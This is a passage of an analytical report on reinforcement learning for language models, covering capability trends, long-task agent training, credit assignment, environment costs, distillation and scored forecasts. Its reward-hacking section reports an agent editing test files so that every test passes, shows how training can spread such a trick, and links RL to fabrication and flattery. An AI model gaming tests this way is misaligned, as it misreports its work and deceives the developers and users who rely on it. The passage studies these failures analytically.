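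However, the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Epoch AI's best-fit date for the speed-up of the frontier as a whole is April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. The date is that early because models without long reasoning also began to improve faster around then. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a pace of about 11 a year. Much of that rise came from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

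This weakens the case that reasoning RL caused the whole speedup, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, and a score near 121 would mean progress in 2023 was faster than it appears. Developers may also have used more RL in models they didn't describe as reasoning models. Some of the change could come from the index, because old and new models were tested on different sets of benchmarks.

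The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that each lab sped up once, when it scaled up RL, and that an industry-wide average obscures these speedups because they happened at different times. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of this for individual companies.

| Company | ECI points per year before | Jump to first major reasoning model | ECI points per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 13.6 in four months (o1) | 14.1 (o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
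| Anthropic | 11.1 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 11.8 in eight months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 16.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5) |
| DeepSeek | 13.4 (V2 to V3) | 6.6 in one month (R1) | 9.6 (R1 to V4 Flash) |

All three companies made large gains with their first major reasoning model, but only OpenAI clearly improved much faster afterward than before. Anthropic and DeepSeek were already improving quickly, perhaps because they were catching up with OpenAI by using methods that others had shown to work. DeepSeek improved more slowly after R1 than before it, although the earlier rate is based on only two models with wide margins of error.

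A single jump in capability and a lasting increase in pace lead to very different forecasts, because a company can't repeat a jump it has already made, while a faster pace keeps adding capability every year. Some of OpenAI's faster gains after o1 came in 2026, when its pretraining loss was also falling. But from o3 to GPT-5.2, when its loss was nearly constant, its capability score still rose about 10 points a year, roughly five times its pace before o1.

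## Training agents on tasks that take hours or days

Between o3 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained about 10 capability points a year while their pretraining loss hardly changed. RL can keep adding capability at that pace only if developers find tasks that their models can't already do reliably. Many of the most valuable ones, such as building a program or running a series of experiments, take people hours or days. Training an agent on such tasks is slower and more expensive than training it on math problems, and it is unclear how far the resulting skills carry over to work that can't be scored automatically.

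### One attempt, from starting state to score

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel and AJ, 2025), illustrates tool use with a question about the population density of Zürich. The model writes a search request between special markers. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the result, a population of 402,762, to the text the model reads next. The model then searches for the city's area, 87.88 km², and uses Python to divide the population by the area. The report gives the answer as 4,586 people per km², but the correct result is 4,583. If an environment's answer key contained that error, an exact-match scorer would give every correct attempt a reward of zero.

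A software repair works the same way but takes many more steps. In a typical environment, a fresh virtual machine holds a copy of a program from just before its developers fixed a bug. The agent receives a description of the bug and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It may search, edit and test hundreds of times before it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens. A scoring program then runs tests, including some that the agent has not seen, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares this reward with those of other attempts at the same bug and adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens that the model wrote, not the text that the tools returned.

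Training agents on long tasks requires a lot of engineering, as Patel and AJ describe. Most environments run on ordinary processors in separate machines, and they have to respond quickly, save their state in case of failure and keep the agent from escaping. An agent that makes 1,000 tool calls at 10 seconds each spends almost three hours waiting. If an environment has a 1% chance of crashing in any given hour, about 8% of eight-hour attempts will crash, and the training algorithm may count those crashes as the agent's failures.

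### How length limits a training run

An RL run of 15 trillion rollout tokens uses about as much compute as pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, but it allows only 15 million attempts of a million tokens each. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, on $2-an-hour chips running at 10% of peak, each attempt would cost about $4.40 and the whole run $66 million. Text returned by tools would make the attempts somewhat cheaper, because the model can process it all at once. Very long texts would make them more expensive, because the model must relate each new token to everything before it.

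Fifteen million attempts is still almost three times as many as R1-Zero made. Time is a tighter limit. If each attempt takes eight hours and each round has to finish before the next begins, a 90-day run allows 90 × 24 / 8 = 270 rounds, even if updating the model takes no time. R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds. More chips would allow more attempts per round but wouldn't shorten each round.

This table shows how the limits change with length if the model produces a million tokens in eight hours, or about 35 per second, and the run uses 15 trillion tokens in 90 days.

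| Length of one attempt | Tokens per attempt | Attempts in the run | Rounds in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10,000 | 1.4 billion | 25,920 |
| 1 hour | 125,000 | 120 million | 2,160 |
| 8 hours | 1 million | 15 million | 270 |
| 1 week | 21 million | 710,000 | 12 |

About 56,000 attempts run at once in every row, so longer attempts mainly reduce how often the model can build on what it has just learned. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, new methods became common only after about 5,000 rounds of RL. Those models were small, and a run with large batches may need fewer rounds. But if an agent has to master one method before it can discover the next, 270 rounds leave much less room for successive discoveries than 10,000 do.

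These limits depend on how long the agent takes, not on how long a person would take. An agent that writes and tests code quickly may do a week of human programming in a few hours. But Patel and AJ point out that processes in biology, materials science and chip manufacturing take a certain amount of time regardless of how fast the model is. If an experiment takes two weeks, a 90-day run has time for six rounds. RL on long tasks should therefore improve software skills sooner than skills that depend on physical experiments, unless developers can simulate the experiments accurately.

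### Which of thousands of actions earned the reward

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions and its repair passes the tests. Because DeepSeek's algorithm gives all 2,000 the same weight, it can separate useful actions from useless ones only by comparing many attempts. Take a choice that the agent makes one way in half of its attempts and another way in the rest, on a task with a success rate near 50%. Suppose the better option raises the chance of success by δ. After n attempts, chance alone produces a typical difference of about 1/√n between the two groups. The real difference is twice that large, and so begins to stand out, when

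n ≈ 4 / δ²

It takes about 100 attempts to detect a choice that changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, but about 40,000 to detect one that changes it by 1 point. If none of the other choices made a difference, about 5% of them, or 100 in 2,000, would still seem to matter by chance.

Attempts at a long task also diverge. By the 500th action, one agent may have rewritten a file that another never opened, so the two no longer face the same choices. General habits are easier to learn because they recur in every task. An agent can learn whether it helps to rerun the tests after each edit from thousands of different repairs, but it may have only a few from which to learn about a decision specific to one program. RL on long tasks is therefore likely to improve an agent's working habits before it teaches specialized strategies.

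### Making long attempts easier to learn from

Developers can reward intermediate steps, such as reproducing the bug or getting more tests to pass. But an agent that earns a point whenever a test starts passing can collect unlimited points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. Subtracting a point whenever a test stops passing removes this incentive. An agent that goes from three passing tests to seven earns four points and loses them if it goes back to three, so its total depends only on how many tests pass at the start and at the end.

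Deciding how much each kind of progress should count is also difficult. Google's AlphaChip, an RL system that arranges components on computer chips, gets a reward based on wire length, congestion and density. According to Patel and AJ, engineers chose the relative weights after extensive experiments, and the system helped shorten the wiring in one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%. When work is harder to measure, people have to decide what counts as progress, and the agent learns to follow their idea of a good plan even if a different order of steps would work better.

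Another method trains a second network, called a critic or value model, to estimate the chance of success from any point in an attempt. The algorithm then credits each action with the change in that estimate:

credit for an action = V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.30. The agent reproduces the bug, which raises the estimate to 0.40, and then edits the wrong file, which lowers it to 0.20. The agent then notices and undoes the mistake, which raises the estimate to 0.45, and writes a patch that passes, which raises it to 1.00. The four actions get credits of +0.10, −0.20, +0.25 and +0.55, which add up to 0.70. With a group average of 0.30, DeepSeek's algorithm would give all four actions, including the mistake, a weight of +0.70 before rescaling.

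The critic has to learn from the same rare final rewards, and its errors distort the agent's training. DeepSeek's algorithm omits the critic, which saves memory. Patel and AJ expected the leading labs to keep using variants of an older OpenAI algorithm that includes one, partly because those labs have more computing power.

Developers can also estimate these chances directly by saving the environment partway through an attempt and continuing from there several times. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed from just before an action and 10 of 16 succeed from just after it, the action seems to have added about 0.38 to the chance of success, with a standard error of 0.16. This is practical near the end of an attempt, since 16 continuations from the 90% mark use only as much compute as 1.6 full attempts. Like the restarts that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used to speed up RL on software repair, this method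 requires an environment that developers can rewind. Developers can restore files on a virtual machine, but they can't take back an email or reset a public website.

Developers can update the model while attempts are still running, instead of waiting for a whole round to finish. If 56,000 eight-hour attempts start at staggered times, about 7,000 finish every hour. Updating the model hourly gives 2,160 updates in 90 days instead of 270. Each attempt then spans about eight versions of the model, so the algorithm learns partly from the behavior of older versions. Khatri and colleagues' model learned faster this way, though on much shorter attempts. But with either this method or Xiaomi's, which pauses long attempts during updates, it still takes eight hours to find out whether a new kind of attempt worked.

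The cheapest approach is to train on short tasks and rely on the skills to carry over. Suppose each action has a small, independent chance ε of ruining the attempt. The number of actions that an agent can complete half the time is then about

0.69 / ε

If an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate of one per 1,000 actions, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 690 actions. Halving the error rate doubles that length to about 1,390 actions, even if the agent never trains on tasks that long. *Composition-RL* provides some support for this idea in math, where training on pairs of linked problems also helped with chains of three.

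The formula leaves out failures that occur only in long tasks, such as forgetting an early decision or building for hours on a mistaken assumption. Short tasks contain few examples of these, so developers probably need to train on some long tasks too. They could use mostly short attempts to reduce common errors and save a run's few hundred slow rounds for the problems that appear only in long tasks.

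### Who builds the environments, and how many they need

Labs build some environments themselves and buy others from startups. Patel and AJ report that labs recruit scientists with PhDs through firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake to write difficult questions and rubrics for judge models to use in scoring the answers. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of RL for Qwen3, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability. Finding such questions takes many trial attempts. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used far more questions, though Alibaba did not say how many.

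For long tasks, building the environments can cost more than the computation. If an agent makes 64 attempts at each task, a run of 15 million attempts needs about 234,000 tasks. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends 20 hours building each one, the tasks would cost about $470 million, roughly seven times the $66 million for computation. If the agent could train on each task 25 times, it would need only about 9,400 tasks, which would cost about $19 million. Tan and colleagues found that 25 repetitions did no significant harm on math problems. If the same is true of long agent tasks, repeating them would save about $450 million in this example.

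Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, argued in 2025 that developers need far more. It compared RL to language modeling before GPT-3, when developers adapted models to one narrow task at a time. GPT-3 could handle many unfamiliar tasks because it had learned from a huge variety of text, and Mechanize expected RL across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect. It estimated that the problems R1 trained on would have taken a person about six years to solve, and that an RL run as large as frontier pretraining would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks. To supply these tasks, it proposed having agents rebuild existing programs from detailed specifications. A scorer can check the rebuilt program by comparing its behavior with the original's.

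Mechanize's figure of 10,000 years uses the early estimate of R1's RL compute, which was probably 50 to 100 times too high. R1-Zero's disclosed training covered at most 333,000 questions, or about three years of work at five minutes each. Repeating the calculation with the corrected compute and this amount of work gives roughly 150,000 to 300,000 years. Longer tasks reduce the years of work needed if the agent uses more computation per hour of human work. If the 234,000 tasks in the example would each take a person eight hours, they amount to 214 years of nonstop work. A run 50 times larger with the same model (6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would need about 10,700 years of work. Mechanize's figure is therefore plausible for long tasks, though its original calculation no longer supports it. Repeating each task 25 times would reduce the work needed to about 430 years.

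The comparison with GPT-3 is more speculative, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in it. Tan and colleagues found that RL on math barely helped with programming, which fits Mechanize's description of narrow training but doesn't show that broad training would do better.

### How agents exploit faulty scoring

An agent that can edit files can sometimes pass tests by changing them. Patel and AJ describe an outside evaluator's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a test file to make every test pass instead of writing code that passed the original tests. Anthropic had noticed this behavior but only partly reduced it. The problem is older than language models. Researchers once trained a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and measured success by the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to turn the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

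Training can spread such a trick quickly. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 16 attempts at a hard repair. In one, it edits the tests and gets a reward of 1. The other 15 are honest, and two of them succeed. The average reward is 3/16, or about 0.19. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus that average, so the trick gets about +0.81, the same as each honest success. But the 15 honest attempts have an average reward of only 2/15, or about 0.13, so their average weight is about −0.05. Training therefore makes the trick more likely and honest work, on the whole, slightly less likely. If none of the honest attempts had succeeded, training would have reinforced only the trick.

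Long tasks make reward hacking worse. Honest attempts succeed less often on difficult tasks, so a trick that always works has a larger advantage over them. An agent that has more tools and takes thousands of actions also has more opportunities to find a trick. Patel and AJ note that engineers often discover a fault in an environment only after an agent has exploited it. Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making rewards clearer and monitoring training, so developers can limit the problem if they work on it. But they have to repeat that work for every new environment, which adds to the cost of building thousands of them.

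A model can also earn rewards for faulty reasoning without cheating. It may misunderstand the rules of a simple game and still win, and training then reinforces the misunderstanding. Patel and AJ suggest this is why o3 often made things up, a problem they say got worse as OpenAI used more RL. The explanation is plausible, but they support it mainly with examples rather than an experiment that varied the reward.

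### From checkable tasks to open-ended work

Tasks in research, management and design rarely have known correct answers. RL on long tasks will have a much larger effect on capability if skills learned on checkable tasks help with this work, or if developers find ways to score it.

There is some evidence of both. Patel and AJ say that o3 learned to work out where a photo was taken, a task that a program could score but that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it on. It zooms in on details, reasons about them and runs calculations, which suggests that tool skills can carry over to new uses. OpenAI also trained models to follow safety rules by having another model score their answers against a rubric, and reported strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. It trained its research assistant, Deep Research, on both questions with known answers and tasks scored by a judge model. More than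 260 physicians wrote rubrics for OpenAI's health test, and similar rubrics could provide rewards for training.

Judgment-based rewards have their own problems, however. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery partly to RL on users' preferences. Rewards based on actual results would avoid this problem, but an agent that designs a six-month research program would have to wait six months for its reward.

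The results on open-ended research are less encouraging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is direct evidence that those agents fell short at the time, but weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing, because measuring a trend would require giving the same open-ended test to several generations of models. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

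METR has compared models over time on one such task, designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design ratings show improvement on open-ended work, but they are too coarse to compare directly with the growth in coding ability.

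Companies' internal data suggest that even ordinary work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on jobs from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to examine the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. According to a report of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), that length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

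Part of this difference may come from the comparison itself, because Naam derived the higher figures from models' general capability scores instead of testing the models on METR's tasks. Employees' requests may also depend on unwritten knowledge of the company, which a model could lack however well it plans. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based estimates, as we would expect if recent training helped more with benchmark-like tasks than with everyday work.

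Researchers who train models disagree about how long this gap will last. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which models excel at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short in the real world. He considers this unlikely because RL already produces some generalization in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, gives more weight to the skills that lag behind. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, its weaker judgment and limited ability to check itself can hold back the whole project. In his view, RL could make models superhuman at checkable steps and still add much less to what they accomplish overall.

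### What agents could do in November 2026

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR updated the measure on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year.

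METR needed longer tasks because the old ones were almost too easy to measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took eight hours or more. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks reduce this problem, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because it is expensive to have several people each spend a week on a test.

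The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

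Doublings of task length also don't all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Beyond that, it rises steadily with each doubling. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So the early part of METR's curve exaggerates how quickly models were improving, and recent doublings represent more progress than some of the early ones.

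It is hard to tell from these measurements which stage of training produced the gains, because METR tests finished systems that combine a base model, RL, software for using tools and a budget of inference compute. RL could explain the strong results on checkable tasks, since labs can train on similar ones. But better pretraining would also make errors less likely at each step, and on long tasks a small reduction in errors greatly extends the horizon.

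The timing of progress is weak evidence of how much RL contributed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the task horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly constant that year, so something other than lower loss, most likely RL and longer reasoning, must have driven much of its improvement. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter still, but by 2026 OpenAI's loss was also falling quickly. A developer could separate the effects of RL and pretraining by running METR's tasks on versions of one model saved before and after its agent training, then repeating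 the comparison with a better base model.

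## When new models imitate what earlier models learned from reward

Once a lab has trained a reasoning model with RL, it can use that model to generate training data for later models. The lab gives the model many problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains a later model to predict those solutions token by token, in either fine-tuning or pretraining. The later model is then imitating solutions that the earlier model learned to produce through RL, which makes it harder to separate RL's contribution from pretraining's.

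### Copying R1

DeepSeek compared imitation with RL on a small model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, by RL on math, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It also fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated, without any RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these single-attempt scores:

| Test | Trained by RL | Trained on R1's outputs |
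|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation won on every test. It even brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 28.9% on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

This doesn't mean that imitation can replace rewards, because the small model benefited indirectly from R1's RL, which started from a much stronger base. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but going beyond human intelligence may still require better base models and more RL.

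### Reasoning traces in pretraining

In early 2025, Epoch AI suspected that xAI had trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on reasoning models' outputs, because it did well on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. That inference relied on a single benchmark, and more mathematical text in pretraining could also have raised the score.

Developers of open models have since disclosed the practice. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of 4 trillion tokens, including about 200 billion (5%) of synthetic reasoning data. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), reasoning data makes up 850 billion of 1,150 billion mid-training tokens, and about half of that reasoning data came from a process designed to prepare the model for RL. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training stage in which every sample contains explicit reasoning. Developers don't always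 name the models that generated this data, so it is unclear how much of it derives from what earlier models learned from reward.

Zyphra added reasoning data even earlier, during base pretraining. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the model handled only about 4,000 tokens at a time at that stage, while reasoning from strong teacher models often exceeded 10,000, so Zyphra trimmed the reasoning and kept the answers. The report cites research suggesting that early exposure to reasoning data brings gains that later fine-tuning doesn't reproduce. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to test this by pretraining four models on different data, one of them without any reasoning data, and then putting them through fine-tuning and RL.

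The measured benefits vary. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic text. Removing the reasoning from that text but keeping the questions and answers lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0% and hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a larger effect from synthetic questions and answers, some of which included reasoning. Adding them to 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining raised a base model's GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9%, though its math average barely changed. Nvidia had modeled the questions on the training sets of public benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

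### A teacher's score for every token

A student that learns only from finished solutions never practices recovering from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation*, in which the teacher grades every token of the student's own attempts, addresses this. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the score for a token as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

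score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose an agent has just seen a test fail. The student assigns a 20% probability to a token that begins a command to open the faulty file, and the teacher assigns it 60%. The score is ln(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1, so training makes that token more likely. If the student instead picks a token that begins an edit to the test, with a probability of 50% from the student and 5% from the teacher, the score is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The student gets a score like this at every token. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives this as one reason the method needs fewer samples than RL on outcomes alone.

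Xiaomi used the method to combine several specialists in one model. It trained separate teachers, mostly by RL, for fields such as math, programming and search, then had a single student learn each task from the teacher that suited it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar pipeline with more than ten specialists, in which distillation entirely replaced the stage of RL on mixed tasks. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two more models that combine specialists this way, and Lambert says the latest GPT models use the technique too.

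| Developer and test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Xiaomi, SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Nvidia, SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Nvidia, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nvidia, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The student usually came close to its teacher and sometimes passed it, perhaps because it learned from several teachers at once. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Nvidia's teacher for general reasoning had trained on 40 billion additional tokens, mostly solutions by DeepSeek-V4 models. The student rarely produced reasoning of that kind, so the teacher had few good steps to reinforce. RL has the same problem with tasks on which a model never succeeds. When Nvidia first fine-tuned the student briefly on the teacher's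 data, the student's final score rose from 33.0 to 44.4 on a web research test, but only from 26.3 to 26.7 on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Paying for a discovery once

Copying spreads the compute used for RL over all the models that learn from its results. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. It needs 100 attempts on average to find one correct solution, which takes 2 × 10⁶ × N FLOP for a model with N active parameters. Another model of the same size can train on that solution with 6 × 10⁴ × N FLOP, about 1/33 as much. If ten later models use the solution, the search compute per model is about three times the compute each needs to train on it.

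Imitation also provides a much denser signal than reward. If R1's 800,000 samples average 10,000 tokens and each token carries 1 bit, they contain about 8 billion bits, compared with at most 5.3 million in the rewards for R1-Zero's entire run. Most of those bits have no bearing on success, but the student gets complete solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

Imitation weakens Ord's case that RL's inefficiency limits how much it can contribute, because a new model doesn't have to relearn from rewards what earlier models already learned. But a model can't copy a solution that no model has found, so labs still face RL's full inefficiency on each harder kind of problem.

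Imitation can make the next round of RL more efficient. If it raises a model's success rate on a set of tasks from 1% to 50%, each pass/fail reward can carry about 12 times as much information. Xiaomi says an advantage of its method is a "self-reinforcing improvement cycle," in which the student goes through RL again and becomes a better teacher. But the company gives no measurements over many cycles, so it is unclear how quickly the gains would shrink.

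In 2025, Epoch AI considered whether this feedback would lead labs to spend the vast majority of their compute on generating and learning from reasoning. It guessed that the balance between developing models and serving users would stay roughly the same. The estimates Lambert presents fit this guess so far. From early 2024 to late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, while RL and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. The total for pretraining and post-training went from 72% to 62%.

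### What pretraining loss then measures

When pretraining text includes the work of RL-trained models, a lower loss no longer reflects only better learning from people. DeepSeek, for example, added data from agents to V4's mid-training to improve its programming. A model that has read many successful repairs by agents should be better at predicting competent code. Part of the recent fall in the loss OpenAI measured on its own code could therefore come from what earlier models learned through RL. The effect would be stronger if AI agents had written some of the test code. We can't tell from the published losses how large either effect is.

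Training new models on earlier models' outputs can distort estimates of RL's share. Suppose RL raises a model's capability score from 130 to 145, and the developer adds that model's solutions to its successor's pretraining data. The successor scores 138 before RL and 150 after it. From these scores, one might attribute 8 points to better pretraining and 12 to RL, but some or all of those 8 points may come from the first model's RL. The developer could find out by pretraining the successor with and without the first model's solutions.

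The same problem affects research on whether RL adds abilities. If a base model solves a problem within 256 attempts, researchers can't assume it learned the method from human writing. DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To rule out exposure to reasoning models, DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore develop reasoning without traces from earlier reasoning models, but researchers can't easily repeat this check on base models whose training data was collected after o1 came out.

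### Whether a copied plan is imitation-derived

Suppose RL teaches an agent to repair programs by generating two hundred patches and keeping whichever one passes the tests. A later model reads thousands of records of this routine in pretraining and does the same. Its plan could reasonably be called either imitation-derived or consequence-driven.

The later model's training rewarded only accurate prediction. If the records had shown a routine that always failed, the model would have learned it just as readily. On this view, the model learned the plan by imitation and should have no special tendency to invent new ways of getting a test to pass. Its plans should stay close to those in its data, which will resemble human plans only if people wrote the data.

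On the other view, the plan is consequence-driven because the routine entered the data by passing tests. That selection took place in an earlier model and in the filter that kept its successes. Training a model on its own filtered attempts is almost the same calculation as RL, except that the model learns nothing from its failures.

A lab that repeatedly filters solutions and trains new models on them is in effect doing a slow form of RL across model generations. The models' plans could then drift as far from human plans as they would under direct RL. Byrnes argued that models can build new sciences only by checking ideas against consequences, which happens here when the lab filters the solutions.

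On-policy distillation can be described as RL even when the student gets no reward for succeeding. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats it as RL in which the teacher's scoring of each token supplies the reward. That reward measures agreement with the teacher, and DeepSeek-V4's formula has no term for whether the attempt succeeded. Xiaomi's formula adds one, so its student learns from the results of its attempts as well as from its teachers. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the extra term in a later Xiaomi model keeps any single teacher from limiting how good the student can get.

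The two classifications are useful for different predictions. A model's own training is the better guide to what it will do when a copied plan stops working, while the plan's origin is the better guide to whether the plan resembles anything a person would do. For that second question, copied plans belong with consequence-driven ones. A plan can be copied several times, as some of Nemotron 3 Ultra's math training shows. DeepSeek trained specialists by RL and distilled them into V4-Pro, Nvidia trained a teacher on V4-Pro's correct solutions, and that teacher then scored Nemotron's attempts. These three rounds of copying would not make a strange but successful method more human.

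Copying gives developers a chance to remove behavior they don't want. Before training on records of software repairs, Nvidia discarded any in which the agent used forbidden commands or cycled endlessly between editing and testing, even if it had completed the task. A pass/fail reward would have reinforced the ones that passed. A similar filter could remove repairs that edit the tests, but filters catch only the patterns developers know to look for. For one set of programming solutions, the only check Nvidia describes is whether the code compiled.

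Developers can also add human examples back. DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. The first version scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but R1 reached 79.8% after more RL and fine-tuning. Its reasoning became easier to read without a lasting loss on this test, though readable reasoning can still describe a strategy that no person would choose. Human text should slow the drift as long as it shows people doing similar tasks. Human text made up most of Xiaomi's pretraining data, but Zyphra reports that long reasoning traces made up at least 75% of the data in ZAYA1's later mixtures.

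## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Since early 2025, researchers have published conflicting forecasts about RL. Some expected its growth to slow once it used as much compute as pretraining, and others expected it to become the main source of progress. Several believed that pretraining had stopped improving. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall". In April, the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI would come to learn mainly from the results of its own actions, because useful human data was running out. In February 2026, however, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly. Even so, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered it plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing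 proposal* that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Caputo | Pretraining may be hitting a wall | Fit OpenAI's losses in 2025, missed 2026 |
| April 2025 | Silver and Sutton | AI will learn mainly from experience | No date; too vague to score |
| May 2025 | Epoch AI | RL compute catches up within about a year, then grows fourfold a year | First part probably right; no data on the second |
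| June 2025 | Patel and AJ | RL could be the last paradigm needed before AGI | Too vague to score |
| August 2025 | Vladimir Nesov | RL gives a one-time gain of less than a year | Probably too low |
| October 2025 | Ord | After one more cheap tenfold increase in RL, inference is what remains | Missed pretraining's renewed progress; the RL part is open |
| November 2026 | Pachocki | Major new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 | Too early; capabilities unspecified |
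| December 2026 | Larsen and colleagues | Existing base models may be enough | Too early |

### Forecasts that RL's growth would slow

Epoch AI based its forecast on two growth rates. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3, which came out about four months later, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute could keep growing at the faster rate only until it made up most of a training run. If it was already more than about a thousandth of the compute in the largest runs, it would catch up within a year or so.

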